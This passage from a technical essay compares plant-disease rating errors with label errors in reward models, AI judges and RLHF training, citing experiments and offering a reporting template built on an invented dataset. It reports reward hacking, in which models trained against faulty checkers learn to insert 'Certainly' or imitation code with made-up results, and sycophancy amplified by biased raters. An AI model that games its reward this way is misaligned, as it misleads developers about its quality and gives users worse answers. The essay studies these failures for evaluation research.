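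### Treatment comparisons and oat rust

Inaccurate raters can also reach the right conclusion about a treatment. In the wheat study *Disease severity estimates*, four raters and an image analysis system assessed leaves from sprayed and unsprayed plots. Rater 1 was almost perfect, with a Lin's coefficient of at least 0.986, while the coefficients for raters 3 and 4 ranged from 0.205 to 0.936. Three of the four raters reported average severities that differed significantly from the measured ones. Yet every rater found a significant difference between the sprayed and unsprayed plots.

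The fungicide's effect was large compared with the raters' errors, so this trial doesn't show that raters 3 and 4 would detect a weak fungicide. A farmer deciding whether spraying is worth the money also needs to know how much disease it prevents. In Todd and Kommedahl's 1994 study of three fungi that rot maize stalks, the choice between image analysis and a visual scale from 1 to 4 did change which fungi differed significantly.

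Jackson, Obert and colleagues (2007), in *Characterization and Mapping of Oat Crown Rust Resistance Genes*, compared three ways of assessing rust on oats: visual ratings, image analysis, and a test for the amount of fungal DNA in the plant. All three detected the same major resistance gene. The genetic analysis accounted for 41 percent of the variation in visual ratings, 52 percent in the image analysis measurements and 64 percent in the DNA test results. One genetic region, which accounted for 4 percent of the variation, showed up only in the DNA data.

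Random rating errors lower these percentages, as they would a correlation, but a rater who doubles every severity does not. Errors in human perception probably explain only part of the gap between 41 and 64 percent. Image analysis removes most of the error in judging visible rust, and that accounts for 11 of the 23 points. The other 12 points are the difference between image analysis and a DNA test, which can also detect fungus that has not yet produced visible rust.

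An AI developer can improve both the raters and what is being measured. Better raters may judge more accurately whether code looks correct, but running the code measures something closer to what the user needs.

### Networks that learn a rater's habits

Engineers also use ratings to train systems that replace the rater. For *Efficient Noninvasive FHB Estimation using RGB Images*, Rößle, Prey and colleagues (2023) photographed about 3,000 wheat plots with Fusarium head blight (FHB), a disease that bleaches the ears. Two raters scored the images, and the researchers trained separate neural networks on each rater's scores. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

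| Weighted kappa on test images | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 with rater 2 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Rater 1 with the network trained on rater 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Rater 2 with the network trained on rater 2 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

In both years, each network agreed with its own rater better than the two raters agreed with each other. Rößle and colleagues conclude that the network's performance is "comparable or superior to that of human raters". But they had no measured severities, and a network can agree closely with its rater by reproducing the rater's errors, like the imaginary camera system that reported double the actual severity.

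Suppose each rater's score is the actual severity plus a habit and a random slip:

score of rater 1 = severity + h₁ + e₁

score of rater 2 = severity + h₂ + e₂

The habit h depends on something visible in the image, such as the number of white ears. A network can learn the habit, because the same sight produces the same error each time, but it can't predict the slip e. A network that learns perfectly from rater 1 will output severity + h₁, and will differ from rater 1 only by e₁. The two raters differ by h₁ − h₂ and by both slips. So the network will agree with rater 1 better than rater 2 does, however large rater 1's habit is.

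The two raters had different habits. In 2021, rater 1 put 23 percent of the images in the three most diseased classes, and rater 2 put 6 percent there. They skipped some images, not always the same ones, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A breeder who discarded every line in those classes would discard far more with one network than with the other.

Rößle and colleagues also tried training on the average of the two raters' scores, which gave markedly worse results, though they don't report the figures or explain why. Networks also transferred poorly from one year to the next. A network trained on rater 1's scores from 2020 had a kappa of only 0.38 with the same rater's scores from 2021. The light, the cameras, the ripeness of the wheat or the rater's scoring may have changed.

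### What random and consistent errors do to a preference

A reward model also learns to predict its raters' judgements, so it can absorb their habits in the same way. Suppose 75 percent of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of A. If slips then reverse 20 percent of the labels at random, A keeps 80 percent of its wins and gains 20 percent of B's, so the labels favour it 65 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). The gap shrinks to 0.62, but A is still ahead.

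In general, if a share p of careful raters prefers A and slips reverse a share s of the labels, then:

share of labels favouring A = 0.5 + (1 − 2s) × (p − 0.5)

When s is below half, the labels favour the same answer that careful raters do, and collecting more labels increases the reward model's confidence in the correct order. When s is exactly half, the labels contain no information about which answer careful raters prefer.

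Consistent errors don't weaken in this way. Suppose A is carefully worded and B is overconfident, and raters give overconfident answers extra credit worth 1.5 on the reward scale. The gap becomes 1.10 − 1.5, or −0.40, and A now wins 40 percent of the time. More labels make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. It will also give the extra credit to overconfident answers that no rater has seen, because overconfident wording predicts which answer wins in its training data, and the labels don't separate that credit from real quality.

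*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this argument to errors caused by raters' state while they work. If raters work under the same conditions, their judgements on certain kinds of question may all shift in the same direction, and the reward model is likely to learn that shift.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how raters who favour answers that agree with the user can teach a reward model that agreement is good, even if the data contain equal numbers of users on both sides of an issue. The raters' biases towards the two sides cancel out, but the labels for both groups of users still reward agreement.

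Some errors depend on the answers without favouring either of them. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines label errors whose probability depends on features of the two items, such as when the items are so similar that the rater confuses them. If the rater is equally likely to err in either direction, these errors only shrink the reward gap between similar items. Errors teach the wrong preference when they mostly favour one kind of answer, much as raters overestimated disease on leaves with many small spots.

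### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) took a public set of 160,800 human preference comparisons, randomly swapped the winner and loser in 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the pairs, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The average reward gap halved with about 16 percent of pairs swapped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. For a preference of 75 to 25, the formula above predicts halving at 23 percent, between the two.

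Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The number of reversed preferences is better evidence of hidden damage than the shrinking gap Wu cites, because halving every gap would leave every ranking unchanged. Compared with a reward model trained on the original labels, the smaller model reversed 11 percent of its preferences after 10 percent swaps and 20 percent after 30 percent swaps. Some of these reversals may involve close pairs on which two models trained on the original labels would also differ.

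Random swaps also made the smaller model rely more on answer length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them swapped. Label errors can therefore give the reward model a consistent bias even when they favour no particular kind of answer.

Which labels Wu swapped also mattered. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model reversed 40 percent of its preferences, nearly as many as with half of all labels swapped at random. Swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps reversed 23 percent. With random swaps, correct labels on similar pairs outweigh the wrong ones, but when every close pair has the wrong label, the model has little left to learn fine distinctions from.

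Fifty people whom Wu recruited for another part of the study agreed with the original labels only 56 percent of the time, so there was already a lot of disagreement before the swaps were added.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used labels that also record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 when a quarter of them were random, and 0.757 when half were. In Wu's experiment, labels carried no information when 50 percent of them were wrong. Making half the labels random does less damage because a random choice between two answers is still right about half the time, so only about a quarter of the labels end up wrong.

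The same study also shifted labels systematically, which did almost no harm, with accuracy staying between 0.808 and 0.846. Such a shift resembles a difference in rater strictness. If it is unrelated to the content of the answers, the reward model can't learn from it to favour any particular kind of answer. But if raters give extra credit for overconfidence, the model could learn to favour it, because that error depends on how an answer is worded. The result therefore doesn't show that consistent errors are safe in general.

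Two experiments measured the effects of label errors beyond the reward model itself. In the first, Wu used a language model to write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model select the answer it scored highest, and scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels had been swapped, the selected answers scored no better than random picks. But the scores the corrupted reward model gave its own selections kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

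*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) swapped 30 percent of preference labels at random, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. That language model won 48.7 percent of its comparisons, against 74.3 percent for one whose reward model was trained on clean labels. Late in training, the quality of the language model with the noisy reward model began to fall.

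Random label errors can cause this kind of decline because a reward model learns from a limited number of labels. By chance, some phrases will appear more often in answers that were wrongly labeled as better. Once trained, the reward model gives those phrases the same undeserved reward every time, and the language model can learn to use them.

Both experiments used another reward model to judge quality. If human raters shared a bias, that model could have learned it too, so these results show the harm from the added errors but not from errors already in the labels.

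### Why optimisation makes consistent errors costlier

If raters in a field trial overrate small spots, the bias affects the conclusion only to the extent that the treatments already differ in spot number, because the ratings don't change the leaves. But training changes a language model in response to its scores, so the model will produce more of whatever the raters overrate.

A common form of reinforcement learning balances higher reward against staying close to the original model. If two kinds of answer have a reward gap of d, the best balance changes their odds as follows:

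new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are overconfident but otherwise as good as the rest, and raters overrate them by 10 points out of 100. In a survey of the model's answers, this bias raises the average score by only 1 point. But if the reward model gives overconfident answers a reward 1 higher than the rest, training raises their share from 10 to 45 percent with a β of 0.5, and to 86 percent with a β of 0.25. The same rater bias then makes the ratings overstate the model's average quality by 4.5 and 8.6 points respectively.

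Plant breeding resembles AI training more than a field trial does, because breeders use scores to choose the next generation's parents. If raters overestimate disease on leaves with many small spots, breeders will tend to keep lines whose leaves have a few large spots. But each round takes at least a season, breeders can select only from the genetic variation in their plants, and the harvest eventually shows whether the selected lines are better. A language model can change its wording much more freely, and training can go through thousands of rounds before anyone reads the answers closely.

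Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different checking errors affect training by teaching small language models to add and subtract decimals. A program could compute the correct answers, so the researchers could introduce exactly the errors they wanted. Moderate random errors slowed learning but usually left the final accuracy about the same. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid that format.

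Consistently accepting wrong answers was much worse. When the checker approved any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy levelled off early. When the checker approved any answer that contained "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports final accuracies of 64.3 percent with "Certainly", 0.6 percent with "python", and 85.6 percent with a correct checker.

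The damage depended largely on how often the model already used the rewarded pattern and whether answers with that pattern tended to be right. Patterns that were rare and unhelpful mostly faded. A rater's preference for an odd phrase may therefore never matter, but a preference for confident answers probably will, because language models write them all the time.

Another of their tests resembles the problem of biased plant raters. The checker first accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. Egashira and colleagues then limited it to one side of that range, either above the correct answer or below it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it consistently pushed them towards overestimating or underestimating.

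Where accuracy had levelled off, using a correct checker on one training step in ten meant that the faulty checker mostly delayed learning instead of stopping it. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker on every second step, and the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct work. This suggests that a modest number of reference items could limit mild biases in human feedback but might not be enough for severe ones. The experiment used arithmetic and yes-or-no rewards, so the proportions may be very different for essays or medical advice.

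### How much noise training can tolerate

Some systems tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of mathematics questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on a standard test, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30 percent, so an error rate that one model tolerates may be too high for another. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a language model, 44 used a Qwen model, which makes it hard to judge how much error models generally tolerate.

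*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error in reference answers. Accuracy in mathematics fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and was already measurably lower at error rates of 20 to 30 percent. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the conflict between results to the kind of error. The wrong reference answers came from a model's own mistakes, so they rewarded errors a model already tended to make, whereas reversing rewards at random favours no particular mistake. They add that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

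Methods for handling noisy labels don't always work. Many assume that errors are random or that their rates are known. In some settings, a leading noise-resistant method did much worse when errors depended on features of the items, and a method with no special protection often did better.

A developer with a limited budget should therefore look first for errors that favour a recognisable kind of answer, even if random slips are more common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* describes a test for such errors in a reward model. The researchers exaggerated one feature of an answer, such as its length, jargon or agreement with the user, while keeping the rest similar. They then compared how often the model and human raters preferred the exaggerated version. To correct a bias, they added training pairs that marked that version as the worse answer. Comparing the model with human raters reveals a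 bias only if the raters don't share it, so for a fault such as overconfidence the developer should use pairs in which the exaggerated answer is known to be worse.

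## Validating human labels, AI judges and reward models

The cheapest time to look for rater errors is before training, when the developer can still correct the labels or collect better ones.

### Checking the labels

Developers should start with hidden repeats, because these need no correct answers. Suppose a rater scores 100 answers twice on a 1 to 7 scale, some weeks apart. Both scores contain random error, so the developer divides the standard deviation of the differences by √2 to get the error in one score. A standard deviation of 0.85 implies a random error of 0.6, and 100 repeats are enough to estimate it to within about 14 percent. With paired comparisons, a rater who slips on a share s of judgements will contradict an earlier choice in 2s(1 − s) of repeats, so one who reverses 18 percent of repeated choices is slipping about 10 percent of the time. Swapping the order of the two answers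 on half of the repeats also reveals raters who favour whichever answer comes first.

Reference items then show whether consistent ratings are correct. They should range from terrible answers to excellent ones, because raters can be accurate at one end of the scale and wrong at the other, just as people overestimate disease mainly on lightly diseased leaves. If a rater's errors at one quality level have a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 judgements at that level are enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.4 points.

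Most of a model's real answers may fall in a narrow band of quality. Coefficients from the full scale are a poor guide there because of range restriction, so the developer should report errors in that band separately, in scale points. The developer should also sort reference items into bands by their known quality. If the developer sorts them by the raters' own scores instead, the top band will include answers that the raters happened to overrate, which will make the raters seem more generous towards good answers than they are.

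Bias and scatter should also be reported separately, because they have different remedies. A rater with a bias of 8 points and a scatter of 6 has a typical error of 10 (the square root of 8² + 6²), and so does a rater with no bias and a scatter of 10. Subtracting 8 from every score removes much of the first rater's error, as long as the bias is stable, but only averaging more ratings reduces the second rater's error.

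The developer repeats the reference test every few weeks to check whether the bias is stable. Human raters may remember the items, so later rounds should use new ones of the same known quality.

### Kappa

Labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" have no average error, so researchers usually report how often raters agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts that figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

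Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 answers, and each accepts 90 of the 100. By chance, both would accept an answer 81 percent of the time and both would reject it 1 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 82 percent. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each rater had accepted 50 answers instead, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80.

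Kappa falls when most items have the same correct label, much as Lin's coefficient falls when leaves are similarly diseased. A report should therefore give the raw agreement and the mix of labels alongside kappa. Weighted kappa, which the wheat network study used, gives partial credit when ratings are close.

### Testing for equivalence

A breeder who wants to replace an experienced rater with a phone app needs to show that the two give the same results. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it starts by assuming there is no difference, and a small trial rarely provides enough data to reject that assumption, even if it is wrong.

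An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption that there is no difference. The breeder first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and assumes that the real difference is at least that large. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, the data pass both tests if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

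Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points of severity, and the differences between app and rater on single leaves have a standard deviation of 7.

| Leaves | Average difference | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −2.1 to 6.1 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

The small trial finds no significant difference, but the app could still be overestimating by 6 points. The large trial finds a real difference on average, but it is too small to matter. On single leaves, the app and the rater will still often differ by more than 10 points, so the app could replace the rater for comparing plots but not for choosing individual plants.

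Plant pathologists often use this approach to compare Lin's coefficients, for instance with and without standard area diagrams. They resample their data thousands of times and compute an interval for the difference between the two coefficients. But some call this an equivalence test even though they set no margin and only check whether the interval includes zero. That is an ordinary test for a difference, and it would count coefficients as equivalent even if the interval ran from −0.20 to 0.25.

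Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether upgrading an AI essay grader changed its agreement with human scores by no more than a set margin of 0.02 in weighted kappa. For an upgrade from Meta's Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the 90 percent interval for the change ran from −0.013 to 0.030. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends past the margin, so the result does not show that the two versions are equivalent. For an upgrade of Anthropic's Claude Opus from 4.5 to 4.6, the interval ran from −0.021 to −0.001. Agreement fell, probably by too little to matter, though the interval extended slightly past the margin.

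### Judging a system against imperfect raters

A model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement between two humans is not an upper limit on a model's performance, though developers often treat it as one. Suppose two raters each label 90 percent of yes-or-no items correctly and make unrelated mistakes. They agree with each other on 82 percent of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a perfect system agrees with either of them on 90 percent.

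A high score against the raters doesn't show that a system is accurate. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 90 percent of the labels are correct. A perfect classifier agrees with 90 percent of them. A classifier that reproduces every wrong label and makes its own mistakes on another 10 percent of items gets the same score, although it is only 80 percent accurate. One that copied the labels exactly would score 100 percent, higher than the perfect classifier. To tell these systems apart, the developer needs to know whether a system's errors coincide with the raters' errors, which takes at least some items with known answers.

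Where no correct answer exists, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the system against one rater at a time and averaging the results. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a certain kind of reply and a chatbot always gives it. Its average score against individuals is 60 percent, the share of people it satisfies. Scoring it against the majority vote of a large panel would give almost 100 percent and hide the 40 percent of people who don't share that preference.

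They also propose a measure called rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined judgement would do as well as the system. To calculate it, a researcher holds out one rater, combines the others' ratings into panels of increasing size, starting with a single rater, and records how well each panel predicts the held-out ratings. The researcher then scores the system against the same ratings and finds the panel size that matches its score.

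Suppose raters scatter around the group's average opinion of each item with a variance of 100. The squared difference between a held-out rater and the mean of k others is, on average, 100 + 100/k:

| Raters in the panel | Average squared difference from the held-out rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 150 |
| 3 | 133 |
| 5 | 120 |
| Very many | 100 |

A system with an average squared difference of 140 falls between the rows for two and three raters. Linear interpolation puts it at 2.6 raters, which means a panel with three raters on 60 percent of the items and two on the rest.

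In case studies by Resnick and colleagues, a classifier that flagged personal attacks on Wikipedia had a rater equivalence of 7.6, and one that judged the credibility of news events had a rater equivalence of 0.48. Reddit votes, used to predict which of two images a person would prefer, had a rater equivalence of 2.4, even though most images had hundreds or thousands of votes. The Reddit figure rose to 11.4 when the researchers treated the human panel's share of votes as a probability. A single vote then counted as near certainty, so the human panels scored badly and Reddit looked better by comparison. Researchers who publish a rater equivalence should therefore state how they combined the human ratings.

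Rater equivalence measures how well a system predicts human raters, so it suits questions of taste much better than questions of fact, where an accurate system can score low. Suppose the raters in the table all overestimate disease severity by 10 points. A scanner that measured every leaf perfectly would have an average squared difference from their ratings of 100 + 10², or 200, giving it a rater equivalence of exactly one.

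### AI essay graders as raters

Language models often score other models in automated tests, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). These AI judges need the same checks as human raters.

For the August 2026 audit, Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 11 of them grade 1,400 essays in English. Each model graded each of its essays three times. The newest Claude models in the study were version 4.6, so the audit left out the strongest models available that month.

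On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing correlations would hardly have revealed this 219-point gap. On the English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15 to 33 percent of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent. The human scores for the Brazilian ENEM essays came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so the differences between judges are better established than the claim that nearly all of them were too strict.

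Separating bias from scatter changes which judge looks best. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest typical error of the 12 judges, at 243 points, compared with 183 for Llama 3.3. With each judge's average bias removed, Sonnet 4.6 had a scatter of about 153 points, at or near the lowest of the 12, and Llama 3.3 had the highest, at about 181. But giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180 points, so even Sonnet 4.6 was only modestly informative.

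Correcting the judges with 100 human-scored essays lowered their average error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays before correction. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. Averaging several grades for the same essay made the judges' errors more repeatable but did little to reduce them, because the judges were already consistent.

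The audit also looked for halo, which occurs when a rater's overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria. It appears as a correlation that remains between a rater's criterion scores after a many-facet Rasch model accounts for the essay's quality and the rater's strictness. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges showed more halo than trained people (0.26 against 0.15), but it compared judges on Brazilian essays with people on English ones. When both scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed. On one set, the judges' median was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. Sunkavalli treats the question as open because the human figures changed greatly with the method of analysis. Requesting each criterion's score separately roughly halved the halo in six of the cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16.

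An AI judge can change overnight when its provider updates it, whereas human raters drift gradually. All five upgrades in the audit changed the judge's strictness, by between 19 and 133 points. Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. A school that upgraded from 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would have recorded a large drop in scores even if its students wrote equally well. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. Developers can reuse the same essays indefinitely if the judge doesn't store earlier sessions. They will probably lose access to old versions, however, as happened with Sonnet 4 during the study.

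AI judges and people may also find different items hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small language models with human raters on 1,600 summaries of news articles. The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. The researchers also measured how far ratings strayed from what each summary's quality and each rater's strictness would predict, and treated large deviations as a sign that a summary was hard to judge. On this measure, the correlation between the two groups was only 0.15.

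Part of the gap may be noise, since eight human ratings only roughly measure how hard an item is. But the models also had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent. A developer who sends human reviewers only the items that people find difficult could therefore leave the AI judge to rate the items it handles worst.

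### When models agree with each other

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared AI judges with people on a more open-ended task. AI systems and simple programs wrote astronomy research questions using only papers published by the end of 2020. A judge then read later papers and decided whether they answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or did not mention it. To test the judging, Mao had two human annotators and five language models label the same 90 questions.

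| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human annotators | 0.17 |
| Professional annotators and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Non-expert annotator and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The humans gave the same label a little over 40 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent expected by chance. A developer who validated Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported a kappa of 0.60, although neither model had a kappa above 0.21 with any human. Two older models had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, largely because both mostly used only two of the four labels.

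Mao blames the labels for the low human agreement, and the instructions probably did leave too much open to interpretation. The non-expert thought later papers had ignored 9 of the questions, while the professionals put the number at 24. But the "two humans" were a non-expert and a professional team, so the kappa of 0.17 doesn't show how well two astronomers would agree. With only 90 questions, each of these kappas also has a standard error of roughly 0.07. That is too large to rank the models by their agreement with the professionals, though it comes nowhere near explaining the gap between 0.17 and 0.60.

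Mao's comparisons between ways of generating questions were more robust than the labels. No two of the three judges ranked a pair of systems in opposite orders, though the weaker judges sometimes gave both systems a zero. A judge's strictness affects both systems' scores, so it mostly cancels when they are compared, as a plant rater's does in a fungicide trial.

### Judging safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good ideas for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. The "correct" choice in each pair is the proposal that a single researcher preferred by at least 2 points out of 5 and with strong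 confidence.

To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues checked those choices against scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The choices matched the scores 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the best model, Fable 5. Guessing on 92 pairs would give between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times in 20, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance. The other models scored as low as about 41 percent, and none of them was distinguishable from guessing.

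Here too, a judge could score higher than the human agreement rate of 77 percent. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and the researcher who set the answer and the one who checked it are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. Agreement of 77 percent then implies that each is right about 87 percent of the time, so a perfect judge would match the set answers about 87 percent of the time. If good researchers want different things, there is no such accuracy to estimate, and the 77 percent measures only how often their preferences match.

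Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement with outside researchers from 53 to 68 percent. Most of the gain came from the filter. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53 to 49 percent after discussion. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59 to 68 percent, but each of those figures comes from fewer than 80 comparisons. The filters also keep only pairs in which one expert saw a clear winner, so people would probably agree less on two ordinary proposals.

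Some of the models' failures look correctable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same prompt. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had made a serious effort, because people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 did little reasoning and no web searches. The benchmark therefore compares quick human judgements with quick machine ones. It still shows that a developer should not yet let these models choose safety projects unsupervised.

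### Why pathologists could trust image analysis

Plant pathologists faced a similar decision when software began to measure disease, and they accepted image analysis as the reference for visual ratings where they could check its results. An operator can lay the software's map of diseased pixels over the photograph to see whether it counted a shadow as disease or missed a faint spot. The operator can also test the software's measurements on a card printed with spots of known area. Pathologists still test software like any other method outdoors, where it often does worse.

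When an AI judge gives an answer 5 out of 7 for helpfulness, the score doesn't show which parts of the answer it was based on, so a specialist can't check it against them. A checklist is easier to check if the judge has to quote the sentence behind each mark, because a specialist can read the sentence and decide whether it supports the mark. A written explanation of an overall score is weaker evidence, because it may not describe what produced the score.

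### Substitutes for a reference value

If nobody can measure the quality of an output directly, a developer can compare ratings with what happens later. Mao's study does this for research questions, and *TastyBench* does it for research papers by measuring how fast they gather citations. Both measures favour fashionable subjects. In a larger test of Mao's method, later papers answered 11 percent of the questions that a program had made by inserting randomly chosen findings into a template, so 11 percent is the baseline a system needs to beat. Outcomes can also take years. Mao froze 200 new questions in August 2026, and nobody can score them before 2031. Someone still has to judge whether the outcome occurred, and the two human annotators disagreed about that.

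When a flaw is planted deliberately, the correct label is known immediately. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave language models legal questions along with ten passages from a manual of criminal law. In half of the cases, they left out the passage containing the answer and everything else from the same part of the manual. The correct response in those cases was to say that the evidence was insufficient, regardless of what any rater thought. Developers can use such cases to test whether a reward model scores an honest refusal above a confident but made-up answer.

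The rest of that benchmark has weaker support. A language model labelled whether each answer was faithful, correct and complete, and the researchers checked its labels against other language models. The other models agreed with 91.7 percent of its preferences, but given the astronomy results, agreement among models is poor evidence that the labels are right. Answer length can also skew the results, because one common scoring method adds up the log probabilities a model gives to each word, and the total falls as an answer gets longer. If the better answers in a test are usually shorter, a model can pass by preferring short answers, so the pairs should balance length.

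Mao deliberately introduced a different flaw by giving the main judge papers retrieved for another question. With the correct papers, the judge had reported relevant later work for 74 percent of the questions. With the wrong papers, it still reported relevant work for 20 percent, which is a rough estimate of its false alarm rate.

Planting flaws in answers tests only whether a judge notices the flaws that someone thought to plant, and these are often easier to spot than natural ones. An answer with four false claims should score below the same answer with two, but nobody can say how far below, so the test can check the order of the scores but not the distances between them.

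A third substitute is an outcome that the score should predict. Disease severity should predict lost yield, and a helpfulness score should predict whether users solve their problem. But easy questions tend to produce both good answers and happy users, which could make a worthless score look predictive. The developer can avoid this by randomly assigning different answers to users who ask the same question. Even then, a biased score may still predict the outcome if the outcome has the same bias. For example, users may ask fewer follow-up questions after a confident wrong answer because they believe it, so a count of follow-ups would support a judge that overrates confidence. Whether the advice worked is a better outcome, though it takes more work to find out.

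A pass on any of these tests applies only to the kind of output tested. Resnick and colleagues warn of a "fixed environment fallacy", the assumption that items stay the same after people start using a classifier. Reinforcement learning is meant to change the model's answers, so the developer should test the reward model again on answers written late in training, including those it scores highest.

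### A reporting template

The entries below describe an invented dataset in which agronomists rated a chatbot's advice on tomato disease. The errors they counted are factual mistakes that could change how a grower treats the crop.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a reward model to penalise factual errors |
| Outputs | 2,400 answers from one language model to a random sample of growers' questions |
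| Raters | 12 agronomists, with random assignment; one rater for 2,100 answers, five for the other 300 |
| Questions asked | Number of errors (guideline version 3); usefulness from 1 to 7 |
| True value | Errors: yes. Usefulness: none agreed |
| Hidden repeats | 240 answers, four weeks apart; random error in one count, 0.6 |
| Agreement on error counts | Exact match 62%, chance 34%, kappa 0.42 |
| Reference items | 120 answers with 0 to 6 planted errors, 40 per agronomist |
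| Bias | −0.5 errors overall; −0.2 on answers with 0 to 2 errors, −0.9 on answers with 3 to 6 |
| Scatter (SD) | 0.7 on answers with 0 to 2 errors, 1.1 on answers with 3 to 6 |
| Range that matters | 0 to 2 errors, which covers 91% of ordinary answers by the raters' counts |
| Drift, week 1 to week 10 | +0.10 errors (90% interval −0.05 to 0.25), inside the margin of 0.30 chosen beforehand |
| AI judge | Model version and test date on file; bias −0.4 and scatter 0.8 on answers with 0 to 2 errors; worth 1.8 raters on usefulness |
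| Reward model | Prefers the answer with fewer planted errors in 71% of pairs one error apart and 94% of pairs three or more apart |
| Later outcomes | None; nobody has followed the growers |
| Unsuitable uses | Quoting the average count as the chatbot's error rate; comparing with counts under guideline version 2 |

The agronomists miss errors, especially in bad answers, so their average count would make the chatbot look safer than it is. This does less harm in training, because worse answers still get higher error counts on average, provided the raters don't miss one kind of error more than others. A bigger concern is that the reward model picks the better answer only 71 percent of the time when two answers are one error apart, and most pairs of real answers will differ by one error or none.
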